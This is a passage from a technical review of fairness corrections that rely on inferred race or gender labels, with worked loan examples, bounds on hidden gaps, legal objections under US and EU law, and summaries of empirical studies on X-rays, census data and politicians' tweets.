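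### How accuracy and group size affect the bound

A more accurate predictor narrows the range of possible true gaps, but the size of the smaller group matters just as much. The table assumes 10,000 repayers. Half of the repayers in each inferred group get a loan, so the measured gap is zero. The predictor misclassifies the same number of repayers from each true group. Each entry is the largest possible true gap in percentage points, which could favor either group.

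| Size of smaller group | 96% accurate | 98% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 42.1 | 21.1 | 10.5 |

A 99% accurate predictor leaves more uncertainty about a minority of 500 than a 96% accurate predictor leaves about two equal groups. At 99% accuracy, 50 of the 500 people inferred to be in the minority belong to the majority, and 50 members of the minority are left out of the inferred group. If the lender rejected the first 50 and approved the second 50, the minority's true approval rate would be 60%, not 50%.

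To guarantee a gap of no more than 5 points, the predictor must be 97.5% accurate with equal groups and about 99.5% accurate with the minority of 500. Overall accuracy is misleading in the second case because assigning everyone to the majority is already 95% accurate.

The range widens further if only some applicants would repay, because all the predictor's errors might be among those applicants. With two equal groups, 98% accuracy and 10,000 applicants of whom half would repay, the gap could reach 8 points instead of 4. The team that trained the predictor cannot rule this out, because it never sees who repays.

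### Correcting for the worst case

The width of the range depends on the attribute predictor, so changing the lending decisions can move the range but does not narrow it. The worst case is smallest when the range is centred on zero. In the 10,000-person example, centring the range reduces the worst case from 0.52 to 0.40, and no change to the decisions can reduce it further.

If the predictor makes equally many errors in both directions, the range of possible true gaps is centred on zero when the measured gap is zero. Correcting the measured gap to zero then also minimises the largest possible true gap. If the errors are unequal, it generally does not. For example, consider a case where true groups a and b each contain 5,000 repayers, and the predictor's only errors are to place 400 of b's repayers in inferred group a. With an approval rate of 80% in both inferred groups, the true gap (a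 minus b) can be anything from −3.2 to 12.8 percentage points. Lowering the rate in inferred group a to 75.6% changes the range to about −8 to 8 points.

The method of Bharti and colleagues extends the post-processing of Hardt and colleagues. For each of the four combinations of inferred group and original decision, it sets the probability that the final decision is positive. Linear programming finds the probabilities that centre the range with the fewest classification errors.

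This limits the worst-case gap but may widen the actual one. In the last example, suppose the 400 misplaced people get loans at the same rate as everyone else in inferred group a. Equal measured rates would then leave no true gap, while the centred solution would create one of about 4 points against group a. But equal measured rates do not by themselves guarantee equal true rates. Generali Lince and colleagues give counterexamples in which a model's outputs are independent of each person's most probable group but still depend on the true group.

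Bharti and colleagues first tested their method on 1,000 simulated classifiers, with an attribute predictor that was wrong for 4% of people. When the errors were equal in both directions, the ordinary correction and the new one did about equally well, and both guaranteed gaps of no more than about 0.15. When all the errors went in one direction, the ordinary correction made the worst-case gap in false positive rates larger than with no correction.

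They then used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The classifier predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and a second model inferred the patient's sex from the image. The second model was wrong for 2.3% of X-rays, labelling men as women in 0.8% and women as men in 1.5%. Before correction, the researchers could guarantee that the true positive rates of women and men differed by no more than about 0.10. Their method lowered this bound to 0.06 with a small loss of accuracy, and the ordinary correction lowered it by less. But the true gap was smaller after the ordinary correction than after theirs. The researchers argue that a developer without true labels could not have known this.

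### Calibration within inferred groups

Equal error rates are not always the right goal. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so a screening model forced to have the same false positive rate at every age could miss more of their cancers. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to two fairness definitions that instead require correct risk predictions in every group.

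*Multiaccuracy* requires the average predicted risk in each group to be close to the share of its members who have the outcome. The groups may overlap, like women and Black women. Let g be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, f the predicted risk, and Y the outcome. The group's violation is

|E[g · (f − Y)]|

If a group makes up 20% of patients and the model predicts an average risk of 40% for the group when 30% of its members are ill, the violation is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

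*Multicalibration* is stricter, because it requires this at each level of predicted risk. Suppose half of the group gets a prediction of 20% and the other half 60%, but the true shares are 30% and 50%. The errors cancel, so the multiaccuracy violation is zero. The multicalibration violation is the weighted sum of their absolute values: 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.02. For both definitions, a model's violation is the largest violation in any group.

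An auditor who has only inferred groups can bound either violation:

violation for the true group ≤ violation for the inferred group + min{err, √(MSE · err)}

Here err is the share of all people whom the attribute predictor misclassifies for that group, and MSE is the mean squared error of the risk predictions. The true and inferred groups differ only in the misclassified people. Each of them can add at most 1/n to the extra term, where n is the population size, so the term is never more than err. It is smaller if the risk model is accurate. For example, it is 0.06 when err = 0.09 and MSE = 0.04.

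The developer cannot change err, but can make the model multicalibrated for the inferred groups. The algorithm finds the inferred group and risk level with the largest error, moves those predictions to the observed rate, and repeats until no large error remains. The bound provably cannot rise if the worst-calibrated inferred group ends up better calibrated than the best-calibrated one was before, and the model's mean squared error does not increase.

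They tested this on two tasks with 2018 Californian census data and on 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert. The table shows the bounds on the multicalibration violation for decision trees.

| Prediction | Hidden attribute | Largest predictor error listed | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Race | 12.2% (white women) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 7.9% (women) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
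| Fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 9.2% (white patients) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The improvements are large mainly because the decision trees were poorly calibrated before adjustment. Two other X-ray models, a logistic regression and a neural network trained on the images, started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and adjusting the models made almost no difference. Their violations for the inferred groups were only about 0.03, so the rest of the bound came from errors in inferring race and sex. These errors probably limit the adjusted decision trees too, since the trees' bounds are not far above the largest predictor errors.

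These bounds are much weaker for small groups than they look, because a group's violation is multiplied by its share of the population. In a group that makes up 5% of patients, the violation cannot exceed 0.05 even if every prediction is as wrong as possible, so a guarantee of 0.13 adds nothing. A separate bound for each group helps only somewhat. The X-ray predictor was wrong about whether a patient was a Black woman for 2.0% of all patients. If Black women were 5% of patients, and the model were perfectly calibrated for the inferred group, the bound would typically be 0.02, which allows an average error of 0.02 / 0.05, or 40 percentage points, in their predicted risk. Reducing this to 10 points would require the X-ray predictor to misclassify no more than 0.5% of patients.

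## Group-specific decision rules that use the inferred attribute at test time

The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which Bharti and colleagues adapted to limit the worst case, treats people differently by group when making decisions. If the system has only inferred groups, an error by the attribute predictor affects how a particular person is treated, in addition to distorting measurements.

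### How the correction works

In its simplest version, the correction consists of four probabilities of a final approval, one for each combination of group and original decision.

Hardt and colleagues represent the options for each group as a four-sided area on a graph of true positive rates against false positive rates. The corners are the results of rejecting everyone, keeping the original decisions, reversing them and approving everyone. A lender can reach any other point in the area by choosing among these policies at random. Equalized odds requires a single point that lies in both groups' areas, and linear programming finds the one with the lowest expected loss.

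Suppose a classifier approves 80% of the people in group a who would repay and 40% of those who would default. In group b, it approves 40% and 10%, respectively. If half of all applicants would repay and both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rates both groups can share are a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 25%. In group a, the lender reaches these rates by keeping each approval with a probability of 62.5%. In group b, it keeps all approvals and also approves each person the classifier rejected with a probability of one in six.

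When the classifier produces a score, one threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds may require a random choice between thresholds. In either case, the lender does not have to know how the classifier works, so the method also suits a model bought from another company.

### Equal inferred groups, unequal true groups

In the 10,000-person example, the classifier approves 2,800 of the 5,000 people in inferred group a and 2,200 of the 5,000 in inferred group b. A lender that knows only the inferred groups wants to approve 50% of each. It withdraws 300 of the 2,800 approvals in inferred group a (10.7%), chosen at random, and approves 300 of the 2,800 rejected people in inferred group b (also 10.7%).

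| | Approved before | Change | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True a, inferred a (4,000 people) | 2,400 | −257 | 2,143 |
| True a, inferred b (1,000 people) | 600 | +43 | 643 |
| True b, inferred a (1,000 people) | 400 | −43 | 357 |
| True b, inferred b (4,000 people) | 1,600 | +257 | 1,857 |

Each inferred group now has 2,500 approvals, so an audit by inferred group measures a gap of zero. But the lender approves 2,786 members of true group a and 2,214 of true group b. The approval rates by true group are 0.557 and 0.443, a gap of 0.114, which is more than half of the original 0.20.

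The measured gap is zero, so dividing it by 0.6 still gives zero. The attenuation rule no longer applies because the correction has made the labelling errors depend on the decisions. The approval rate is now 64.3% for the members of group a whom the predictor misclassified and 53.6% for those it classified correctly. An auditor could detect the remaining gap with a different attribute predictor. If that predictor were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, the measured gap would be 0.6 × 0.114, or about 0.07.

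### Classifiers that do not use the label at test time

A developer could instead retrain the classifier until the inferred groups have equal approval rates, and then run it without group labels. If the predictor's errors are still independent of the outcome, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap, so closing the measured gap also closes the true one.

In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) prove this for any number of groups and several definitions of fairness, including demographic parity and equalized odds. In their setting, people report their own group through a survey technique called randomised response. Each person gives the true answer with a known probability and otherwise names another group at random, which protects privacy because nobody who sees an answer can be sure it is true. With two groups and an 80% chance of a true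 answer, the errors are like those in the 10,000-person example.

With two groups, this follows from the attenuation rule. With more groups, each measured rate is a weighted average of several true rates, and under randomised response the measured rates are equal only if the true rates are equal. This is not guaranteed with an attribute predictor. If the predictor cannot distinguish two small groups, their measured rates can be equal even when their true rates differ.

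The equivalence can fail when the classifier uses the reported label. In the population of 9,000 members of a and 1,000 members of b, 80% accuracy puts 7,200 members of a and 200 of b in inferred group a, and 1,800 members of a and 800 of b in inferred group b. If everyone would repay, a classifier that Mozannar and colleagues construct would approve 3,700 members of a in inferred group a, 1,300 members of a in inferred group b, and nobody else. The approval rate is 50% in both inferred groups, but every member of b is rejected.

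Their construction also works in reverse. A classifier that approves 62.5% of the correctly labelled people and none of the others would approve half of each true group, but an audit by inferred group would measure rates of 61% and 19%.

Both classifiers are contrived, because they would have to recognise mislabelled people from their other data. The hidden gap in the first one also disappears when the groups are the same size within each outcome. Ordinary post-processing can go wrong without recognising these people, and in the 10,000-person example it left a gap between groups of equal size.

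### Adjusting the rule for known errors

A lender that knows the error rates can choose a correction that equalises the true groups, even though it applies the correction by inferred group. With 80% accuracy, a member of a faces the rule for inferred group a with probability 0.8 and the rule for inferred group b with probability 0.2. If p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of a final approval in the two inferred groups after a given original decision, then

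probability for a member of true group a = 0.8 · p(a) + 0.2 · p(b)

Mozannar and colleagues use this relation to modify the linear program of Hardt and colleagues so that its constraints apply to the true groups. In the 10,000-person example, the lender would withdraw a quarter of the approvals in inferred group a and approve a quarter of the rejected people in inferred group b. True group a would lose 600 approvals and gain 100, while true group b would gain 600 and lose 100, so each would end with 2,500 approvals.

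An audit by inferred group would now measure approval rates of 42% for group a and 58% for group b. The lender would appear to favour b by 16 percentage points, even though the true groups have equal approval rates. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, keeping total approvals at 5,000. A negative gap means that group b has the higher approval rate.

| Accuracy in each group | True gap left after equalising the inferred groups | Decisions changed to equalise the true groups | Measured gap once the true groups are equal |
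|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.062 | 1,160 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.114 | 1,400 | −0.16 |
| 60% | 0.185 | 2,600 | −0.48 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 5,000 | −1.00 |

In the last row, the lender rejects everyone in inferred group a and approves everyone in inferred group b. The inferred labels in that row are no better than coin tosses, so the lender is in effect deciding every application at random.

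Mozannar and colleagues tested a two-step method on the Adult census data, with gender reported through randomised response. They first trained an income classifier to be approximately fair between the reported groups without taking the gender label as an input, and then applied the modified post-processing. The second step reduced the gap between women and men at every privacy level they tried, but also made the classifier less accurate.

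The adjustment requires the same independence assumption as the attenuation rule, as well as the error rates. Under randomised response, the lender knows these rates because it sets them. For an attribute predictor, the lender would have to estimate them from people whose true group it knows.

### Noisy labels in training, true labels at test time

Some decision makers lack reliable group labels for past cases but can see each new person's group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* proves that, in this setting, the unmodified correction cannot increase the original gap if two conditions hold. First, within each true group and outcome, the labelling errors must be unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Second, for each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates must add up to no more than one, and neither group can be entirely mislabelled.

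The proof also limits the gap that remains:

new gap ≤ (α + β) · original gap

Here α and β are again the shares of people in the two inferred groups who were wrongly placed there, but counted among people with the same outcome. The lender measures only 1 − α − β of the gap, so it can leave the rest uncorrected. The same algebra applies to demographic parity. In the 10,000-person example, the limit is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the actual remaining gap would be 0.071.

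When inferred labels were also used at test time, the remaining gap was 0.114. For two equally large groups, label errors then weaken the correction twice. The lender estimates the gap at 0.6 of its true size, and it applies the remedy to the wrong people a fifth of the time, which multiplies the effect by 0.6 again. Up to 1 − 0.36 = 64% of the original gap can remain, compared with 40% when the lender sees the true group when applying the remedy. So if their errors are independent of the outcome, inferred labels still reduce the gap, but by less than true labels would.

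A very accurate predictor of group membership can still do harm if its errors depend on the classifier's decisions. In a counterexample from the paper, restated here in numbers of people, groups a and b each have 2,000 repayers and 2,000 defaulters. The classifier approves 1,300 repayers in group a, 1,200 repayers in group b, and no defaulters. The predictor gets the group wrong for 105 of the 8,000 people, all of them rejected repayers from group a whom it places in group b.

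This raises the measured approval rate of repayers in a to 1,300 / 1,895, or 68.6%, and lowers the rate in b to 1,200 / 2,105, or 57.0%. To equalise them, the correction keeps 83% of the approvals in a. Applying it to the true groups produces rates of 54% in a and 60% in b. A 5-point gap in favour of a therefore becomes a 6-point gap in favour of b, although the predictor was right for almost 99% of people.

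The researchers also tested the method on survey data about drug use from 1,885 people. They inferred gender from two personality scores, which was right only 60% of the time, and used other features to predict who had taken a given drug in the last ten years. For amphetamines, the gap in true positive rates between women and men was 8.5 points before correction, 7.6 after a correction built on inferred gender and 4.3 after one built on true gender. For LSD, the correction built on inferred gender widened the gap from 7.6 to 9.5 points.

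Across 15 drugs, 25 of the 30 gaps in true and false positive rates shrank. The paper attributes the exceptions to small samples. But for five of the drugs, the gaps nearly vanished because the corrected classifier predicted that almost nobody had used them.

Correction usually lowers accuracy less with noisy labels than with true ones, because noisy labels make the classifier look fairer and the correction therefore changes less. For amphetamines, 31.7% of predictions were wrong before correction, 33.9% after correction with inferred gender, and 35.2% after correction with true gender.

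In a further experiment, the researchers corrupted the labels in the Adult data and in data from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The results matched the theory when they flipped labels at random. They also tried flipping labels only for people whom the classifier had misjudged, so that the label errors depended on its decisions. On the Adult data, even a moderate number of these flips made the gap far larger than it had been without correction.

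### Labels inferred from the classifier's own inputs

Randomised response produces errors that do not depend on a person's other data. When an attribute predictor and a classifier use the same inputs, as in the comment filter example, the predictor's errors and the classifier's decisions are usually statistically dependent. The proposition of Mozannar and colleagues then does not apply, even to a classifier that formally ignores the group.

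Generali Lince and colleagues prove this with a small example, which they describe as probably folklore. In a version with 5,000 people in each group, a lender has one score for each applicant, and the scores are spread evenly within each range below. The lender infers that each applicant belongs to the group that is most probable given their score.

| Original score | Members of a | Members of b | Inferred group | Corrected score |
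|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 4,000 | 0 | a | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0 | 3,000 | b | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | b | 0.55 to 0.80 |

The correction adds 0.3 to the scores in inferred group a and subtracts 0.2 from those in inferred group b. Both inferred groups then have scores spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so the corrected score is independent of the inferred group. If the lender approves everyone above 0.55, it approves half of each inferred group, but it approves 3,000 (60%) of the true members of a and only 2,000 (40%) of the true members of b.

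The predictor in this example is 90% accurate. All its mistakes are on the highest-scoring members of group a, who remain above the threshold even after the correction treats them as members of b. The corrected score depends only on the original score, so the finished program doesn't need a group label.

In a second counterexample, the correction is designed for the true groups. Scores in group a are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and scores in group b from 0.5 to 1. With true labels, the correction makes the two distributions identical, and a suitable threshold approves half of each group. With inferred labels, the same threshold approves 25% of a and 50% of b.

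The researchers then simulated 10,000 people with two features, only one of which was related to group membership. When the relation was moderate, with that feature identifying the group correctly about 72% of the time, the correction based on inferred labels could not bring the groups as close together as methods that used group probabilities. Making the relation stronger did not help until it was almost perfect.

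Results on three real data sets varied widely. The models predicted age for women and men in the Adult data, first-year grades for white and non-white law students, and violent crime rates for US communities with white and non-white majorities. The table shows how much of the original difference between the two groups' predictions remained after full correction. The difference is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's.

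| Information used at test time | Adult | Law students | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable group | 85% | 37% | 23% |
| Average of the two group-specific corrections, weighted by probability | 110% | 46% | 27% |
| Group probabilities, with a correction designed for them | 7% | 11% | 9% |
| True group | 6% | 11% | 13% |

Weighting the corrections by probability left more of the difference than using the most probable group, so the failure does not come only from turning probabilities into hard labels. The third row is the researchers' own method, which accounts for uncertainty about each person's group when computing the correction. It nearly matched the results with true groups, but it raised the mean squared error by 90% on the communities data, compared with 71% when using the most probable group.

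### Legal and ethical objections

US law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Setting a separate threshold for each race is explicit disparate treatment, and lending rules generally forbid it. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Inferring a person's group instead of asking for it is unlikely to make group-specific thresholds lawful, because a lender that acts on a guess about race is still considering race.

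Developers can avoid explicit group-specific rules by using group labels only in training, so that the finished classifier treats two people with identical data identically. But such a classifier may still infer the group implicitly. According to Generali Lince and colleagues, the most accurate fair prediction without access to the group still depends on the person's probability of belonging to each group. Someone who objects to being judged by a guess about their race could reasonably object to such a classifier too.

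In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that an inferred ethnicity falls under this rule even when it is wrong, because information does not have to be true to count as personal data. The rule can also cover the surname or postcode used to infer it. Some scholars would include such inputs only if they allow a reliable inference. On that view, a more accurate attribute predictor brings more of a company's ordinary data under the rule.

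These restrictions do not cover gender, but equal-treatment law does. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums.

The AI Act makes an exception to the restrictions on special-category data for finding and correcting bias. Even after the July 2026 amendment widened it, the exception covers only strictly necessary processing, and organisations must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit a correction in training better than one at test time. To correct bias in training, a lender needs labels for a fixed set of past cases and can then delete them, whereas post-processing requires a label for every new applicant for as long as the system runs. Those labels are also harder to justify as strictly necessary if retraining would remove the gap without them. Papageorgiou's criteria for necessity,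 developed for the 2024 version of the Act, include effectiveness, and a correction that leaves more than half of the gap, as in the 10,000-person example, would do poorly on that criterion.

The GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects when they are based on special-category data. Such decisions require the person's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. This applies even if a lender cannot retrain a model it bought from another company and deletes each label as soon as it has made the decision. It is debatable whether the AI Act's exception provides that legal basis for decisions about individuals, or only for testing and repairing the system.

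The ethical objection is that these rules can harm people whose group the predictor gets wrong. In the 10,000-person example, ordinary post-processing withdraws loans from 43 members of b, the group it is supposed to help, because the predictor placed them in a. The version adjusted for known errors withdraws loans from 100 such people. If a lender used BISG, they would disproportionately be Black residents of mostly white areas. They would not know that they had lost the loan because of a guess about their race, so they could not correct the guess.

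The correction benefits group b as a whole, which gains 214 loans from the ordinary version and 500 from the adjusted one. Corrections with true labels also take loans from individuals, in this case 500 members of a, and doing nothing preserves a gap of 20 points. These are good reasons to correct the gap, but a rejected member of b could still ask why the lender should have relied on a guess about their group.

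Letting applicants see and change their inferred group would answer much of this objection. Lenders could instead ask applicants for their group through randomised response. This would avoid inference and produce errors at known rates, but lenders would still apply the wrong group's rule to some people. US card and car lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, so they can do neither.

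## Six corrections tested with gender inferred from tweets

In theory, inferred labels do more damage when a system uses them to decide about new people than when a developer uses them only in training. Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, compared six common corrections, covering both uses. They conclude that an attribute predictor with 75% accuracy is good enough to make a classifier fairer. This conflicts with the advice of Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, not to use inferred labels in fair rankings unless they are extremely accurate.

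### How the corrections use group labels

| Correction | How it works | Labels at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Drops random training cases from over-represented groups and repeats cases from under-represented ones | No |
| Reweighting | Weights the training cases so that group and outcome are no longer related | No |
| Disparate impact remover | Changes the values of each input until both groups have the same distribution | Yes |
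| Adversarial debiasing | Trains the classifier against a second model that tries to guess the group from its predictions | No |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Retrains the classifier with different penalties for errors to find the most accurate version within a limit on unfairness | No |
| Threshold optimizer | Sets a separate score threshold for each group | Yes |

The threshold optimizer is the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. The disparate impact remover changes the training data, but it also has to convert each new person's inputs based on their group. Suppose women typically use 12 emojis in their posts and men 4, and the remover moves both typical values to 8. If the predictor labels a woman with 12 emojis as a man, the remover treats her value as unusually high for a man and leaves it well above 8.

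Wang and Singh measured fairness as the lower group's rate of positive decisions divided by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 is the threshold that US employment regulators use. They measured the attribute predictors by balanced accuracy, which for gender is the average of the shares of women and men labelled correctly. The corrections used inferred labels, but the researchers always calculated the final ratio with true ones.

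### Simulations with randomly flipped labels

The simulations used two data sets with known groups. One contains 7,214 people scored by COMPAS, grouped as Black or non-Black, and the classifier predicted whether they would reoffend. The other contains 30,000 credit card clients, grouped as women or men, and the classifier predicted whether they would default. Without correction, the ratio was 0.668 for COMPAS and 0.861 for the credit card data.

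The researchers flipped group labels at random to simulate predictors at eleven levels of accuracy, from 0% to 100%. At each level they tried three error patterns. At 80%, for example, the predictor was right for 80% of each group, for 88% of the first group and 72% of the second, or the reverse.

The corrected classifiers predicted reoffending and default about equally well at every level of label accuracy. For the four corrections that use labels only in training, the fairness ratio rose steadily as the labels became more accurate. All six corrections gave similar ratios when the labels were 70% to 80% accurate. Above 90%, the threshold optimizer gave the best ratios.

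For the threshold optimizer and the disparate impact remover, the ratio was lowest near 50% accuracy and high at both ends. A predictor that is always wrong about a two-valued attribute sorts people into the right two groups but swaps the groups' names. A correction that equalises the two groups doesn't depend on the names, so it works as well at 0% accuracy as at 100%. In the 10,000-person example, ordinary post-processing leaves a gap of 0.114 with labels that are 80% accurate, and would leave the same gap with labels that are 20% accurate. At 50%, the labels contain no information about the group, so the correction doesn't reduce the gap.

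Wang and Singh attribute the V to the use of labels at test time, but the same symmetry should hold in training. Reweighting, for example, calculates weights from how often each labelled group has each outcome, so swapping every label leaves each person's weight the same. Yet the ratios of the four training-only corrections kept falling as accuracy dropped below 50%. The paper attributes this to reweighting favouring the wrong group, which could happen if the program had been told in advance which label marks the disadvantaged group. This matters little in practice, because a developer who knew that a predictor was wrong more than half the time could swap its labels.

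The three error patterns gave almost the same results. They differed only in how the errors were divided between the groups, and differences of this size have little effect on measured gaps when the groups are about equally large. In all three, the researchers flipped labels at random within each group, so the simulations did not test errors that depend on the decisions. Such errors can make even a very accurate predictor harmful.

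Random errors also reduced the benefit of corrections that use labels only in training. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, when errors are random, equal rates for the inferred groups imply equal rates for the true ones. Their proof concerns the finished classifier's decisions, whereas reweighting equalises rates only in the training data. Suppose the 10,000-person example describes past loans, of which 60% in group a and 40% in group b were repaid. With labels that are 80% accurate, reweighting gives repayers a weight of 0.89 in inferred group a and 1.14 in inferred group b, and does the reverse for defaulters. The weighted repayment rate is then 50% in both inferred groups, but still 56.5% in true group a and 43.5% in true group b. A classifier trained on these data can learn a gap of 13 points, compared with 20 before reweighting.

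It is harder to explain why adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient reduction lost effectiveness, since both act on the classifier's predictions. They may have stopped before the inferred groups were fully equal, which would leave a larger gap between the true groups. The loss may also depend on the data and the definition of fairness. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) flipped sex labels at random and found that reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction still worked well.

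### Politicians' gender and party

Wang and Singh then tested real attribute predictors on 736 politicians who had made their gender and Twitter accounts public. The classifier predicted from their tweets whether they were Democrats or Republicans. Three existing models inferred their gender, one from the text of the tweets, another from text and emojis, and the third from text and images.

The model that used emojis had the highest balanced accuracy, 76.5%, followed by the image model with 75.6% and the text model with 72.2%. All three labelled men correctly more often (83% to 88%) than women (57% to 68%).

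The table shows the ratio of positive rates between women and men after each correction. Without correction, the ratio was 0.52. The last column shows how much of each correction's improvement over 0.52 remained when the image model's labels replaced true gender.

| Correction | Text and images | Text and emojis | Text only | True gender | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.899 | 46% |
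| Reweighting | 0.718 | 0.695 | 0.709 | 0.908 | 51% |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.672 | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.843 | 47% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.862 | 47% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 57% |
| Threshold optimizer | 0.713 | 0.704 | 0.708 | 0.939 | 46% |

Every correction with inferred gender made the classifier fairer, and balanced accuracy went from 84% to between 82% and 84%. But the improvement was only about half of that with true gender. The best ratio was 0.733 with inferred gender and 0.939 with true gender. The ratio was above 0.8 after every correction with true gender, but below 0.8 whenever gender was inferred.

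These results come from only about 147 politicians, because the researchers used the other 80% for training. If 50 of the 147 were women, and the classifier gave half of the men a positive prediction, changing the prediction for one woman would move the ratio by 0.04. With gender inferred by the image model, the best and worst corrections differ by only 0.06.

The researchers say that fivefold cross-validation, which tests the classifier on a different fifth of the data each time, made a negligible difference. But even cross-validated ratios are uncertain in samples of this size. In *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, Wang and Singh (2023) used cross-validation to predict gun ownership from the tweets of 541 people and attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines from the tweets of 473. The standard errors of the same ratio were mostly between 0.05 and 0.10. An error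 of that size would not account for the improvement over 0.52 or the advantage of true gender, both of which appear with all six corrections, but it is large enough to make the order of the corrections within a column unreliable. It could also explain why the least accurate gender model gave a better ratio than the most accurate one for four of the six corrections.

The test is still more realistic than the simulations, because the errors were not random. The gender models and the party classifier used the same tweets, so the gender models' errors were probably related to the party classifier's predictions, as in the comment filter example. The study did not measure how strongly they were related.

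Party is also an unusual outcome for a fairness test, since neither prediction is a benefit. Women in US politics are more likely than men to be Democrats, so even a perfect classifier would probably have a ratio below 1. A company trying to make loans or job offers fairer would have more reason to equalise the rates.

### Why the threshold optimizer lost the most

Wang and Singh rank the corrections by how much the ratio falls when inferred labels with about 75% accuracy replace true ones. Across the three data sets, the threshold optimizer and resampling were the most sensitive, and the disparate impact remover was the least. Both the threshold optimizer and the disparate impact remover need labels at test time, so that need can't be what makes a correction sensitive.

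The paper's explanation is that the threshold optimizer and resampling use the gender label directly, while the disparate impact remover uses it indirectly, to adjust the distribution of the inputs. This is plausible because, with the threshold optimizer, a wrong label applies the wrong cut-off to a person, which may reverse the decision if their score is near the threshold. The remover changes many inputs by different amounts, and the classifier may give little weight to those that change most.

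But the results for politicians suggest a simpler reason, which is that the threshold optimizer had improved the ratio more with true gender. It raised the ratio from 0.52 to 0.939, while the disparate impact remover raised it only to 0.843. With the image model's labels, the threshold optimizer kept 46% of its improvement and the remover kept 47%. The threshold optimizer's ratio fell further, by 0.226 compared with 0.171, but was still higher than the remover's.

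A small loss is therefore a poor reason to choose a correction. The paper recommends methods such as the disparate impact remover when the attribute predictor is only about 75% accurate. But among the politicians, exponentiated gradient reduction gave the highest ratio with all three gender models, and with the image model's labels it also lost slightly less than the remover. The differences are too small to establish which correction is best, but they don't support preferring the remover.

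### Rankings with error rates from real tools

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson studied an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its job candidate search. The algorithm reorders a ranked list so that each group has its proportional share of the places at every rank. For example, if 30% of the candidates are women, the first ten places must include at least three women. The algorithm needs a group label for everyone it ranks, so it uses the attribute at test time.

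The researchers measured the error rates of five inference tools and used those rates to mislabel people. Three tools infer race from names, one infers gender from names, and one infers both from photographs. The researchers tested the four name-based tools on voter records from North Carolina and the photo-based tool on a collection of face images.

In simulations, the rankings became less fair as the error rate rose, and at low accuracy some reordered lists were less fair than the originals. One of the measures estimates how much attention each group receives from people reading down the list. The uncorrected lists were sometimes already quite equal by this measure, so a correction with wrong labels could easily make them worse. In one population, the group with the least attention per person received 91% as much as the group with the most.

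The researchers then used real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 start-up founders and 1,115 equestrians. They divided people by race and gender, and dropped groups that made up less than 1% of a list. Gender was self-reported, but race was the majority judgement of three crowd workers who looked at each photograph, so the best-case ranking used perceived race.

For the chess players, every ranking with inferred labels was much less fair than this best case, and one was less fair than the original list. The race tool used for that ranking labelled 15 white and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as white. The algorithm could then fill places meant for Hispanic men with white and Asian men, and actual Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the top places than before the correction. The tools also labelled some high-ranked Asian men as women, so the algorithm moved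 actual women up less than it should have, and they received less attention than in the original list.

The original ranking of the founders was already close to the best case. All five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian. One tool also mislabelled three high-ranked Black men. To make up for their apparent absence, the algorithm moved two low-ranked Black men close to the top, which left Black men over-represented.

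The equestrian rankings look better on average, since those made with inferred labels were fairly close to the best case. But the correction put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they did not have in the original list. The algorithm also moved some white women sharply up the ranking because the tools had labelled them as Asian men.

### How far the 75% rule holds

The two studies disagree partly because they set different tasks. Wang and Singh always used two groups, and they restrict their advice to that case. Ghosh and colleagues used up to eight, some of them very small. Even when a tool is accurate, most of the people it assigns to a small group can belong to other groups. If those people score higher than the group's true members, they can take all the places that the algorithm reserves for the group.

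A single labelling error also has more influence on a ranking than on a classifier's positive rate. One mislabelled person near the top takes a place that many readers see, and the algorithm moves other people to compensate. The positive rate is an average over the whole group, so one error changes it little unless the group is small.

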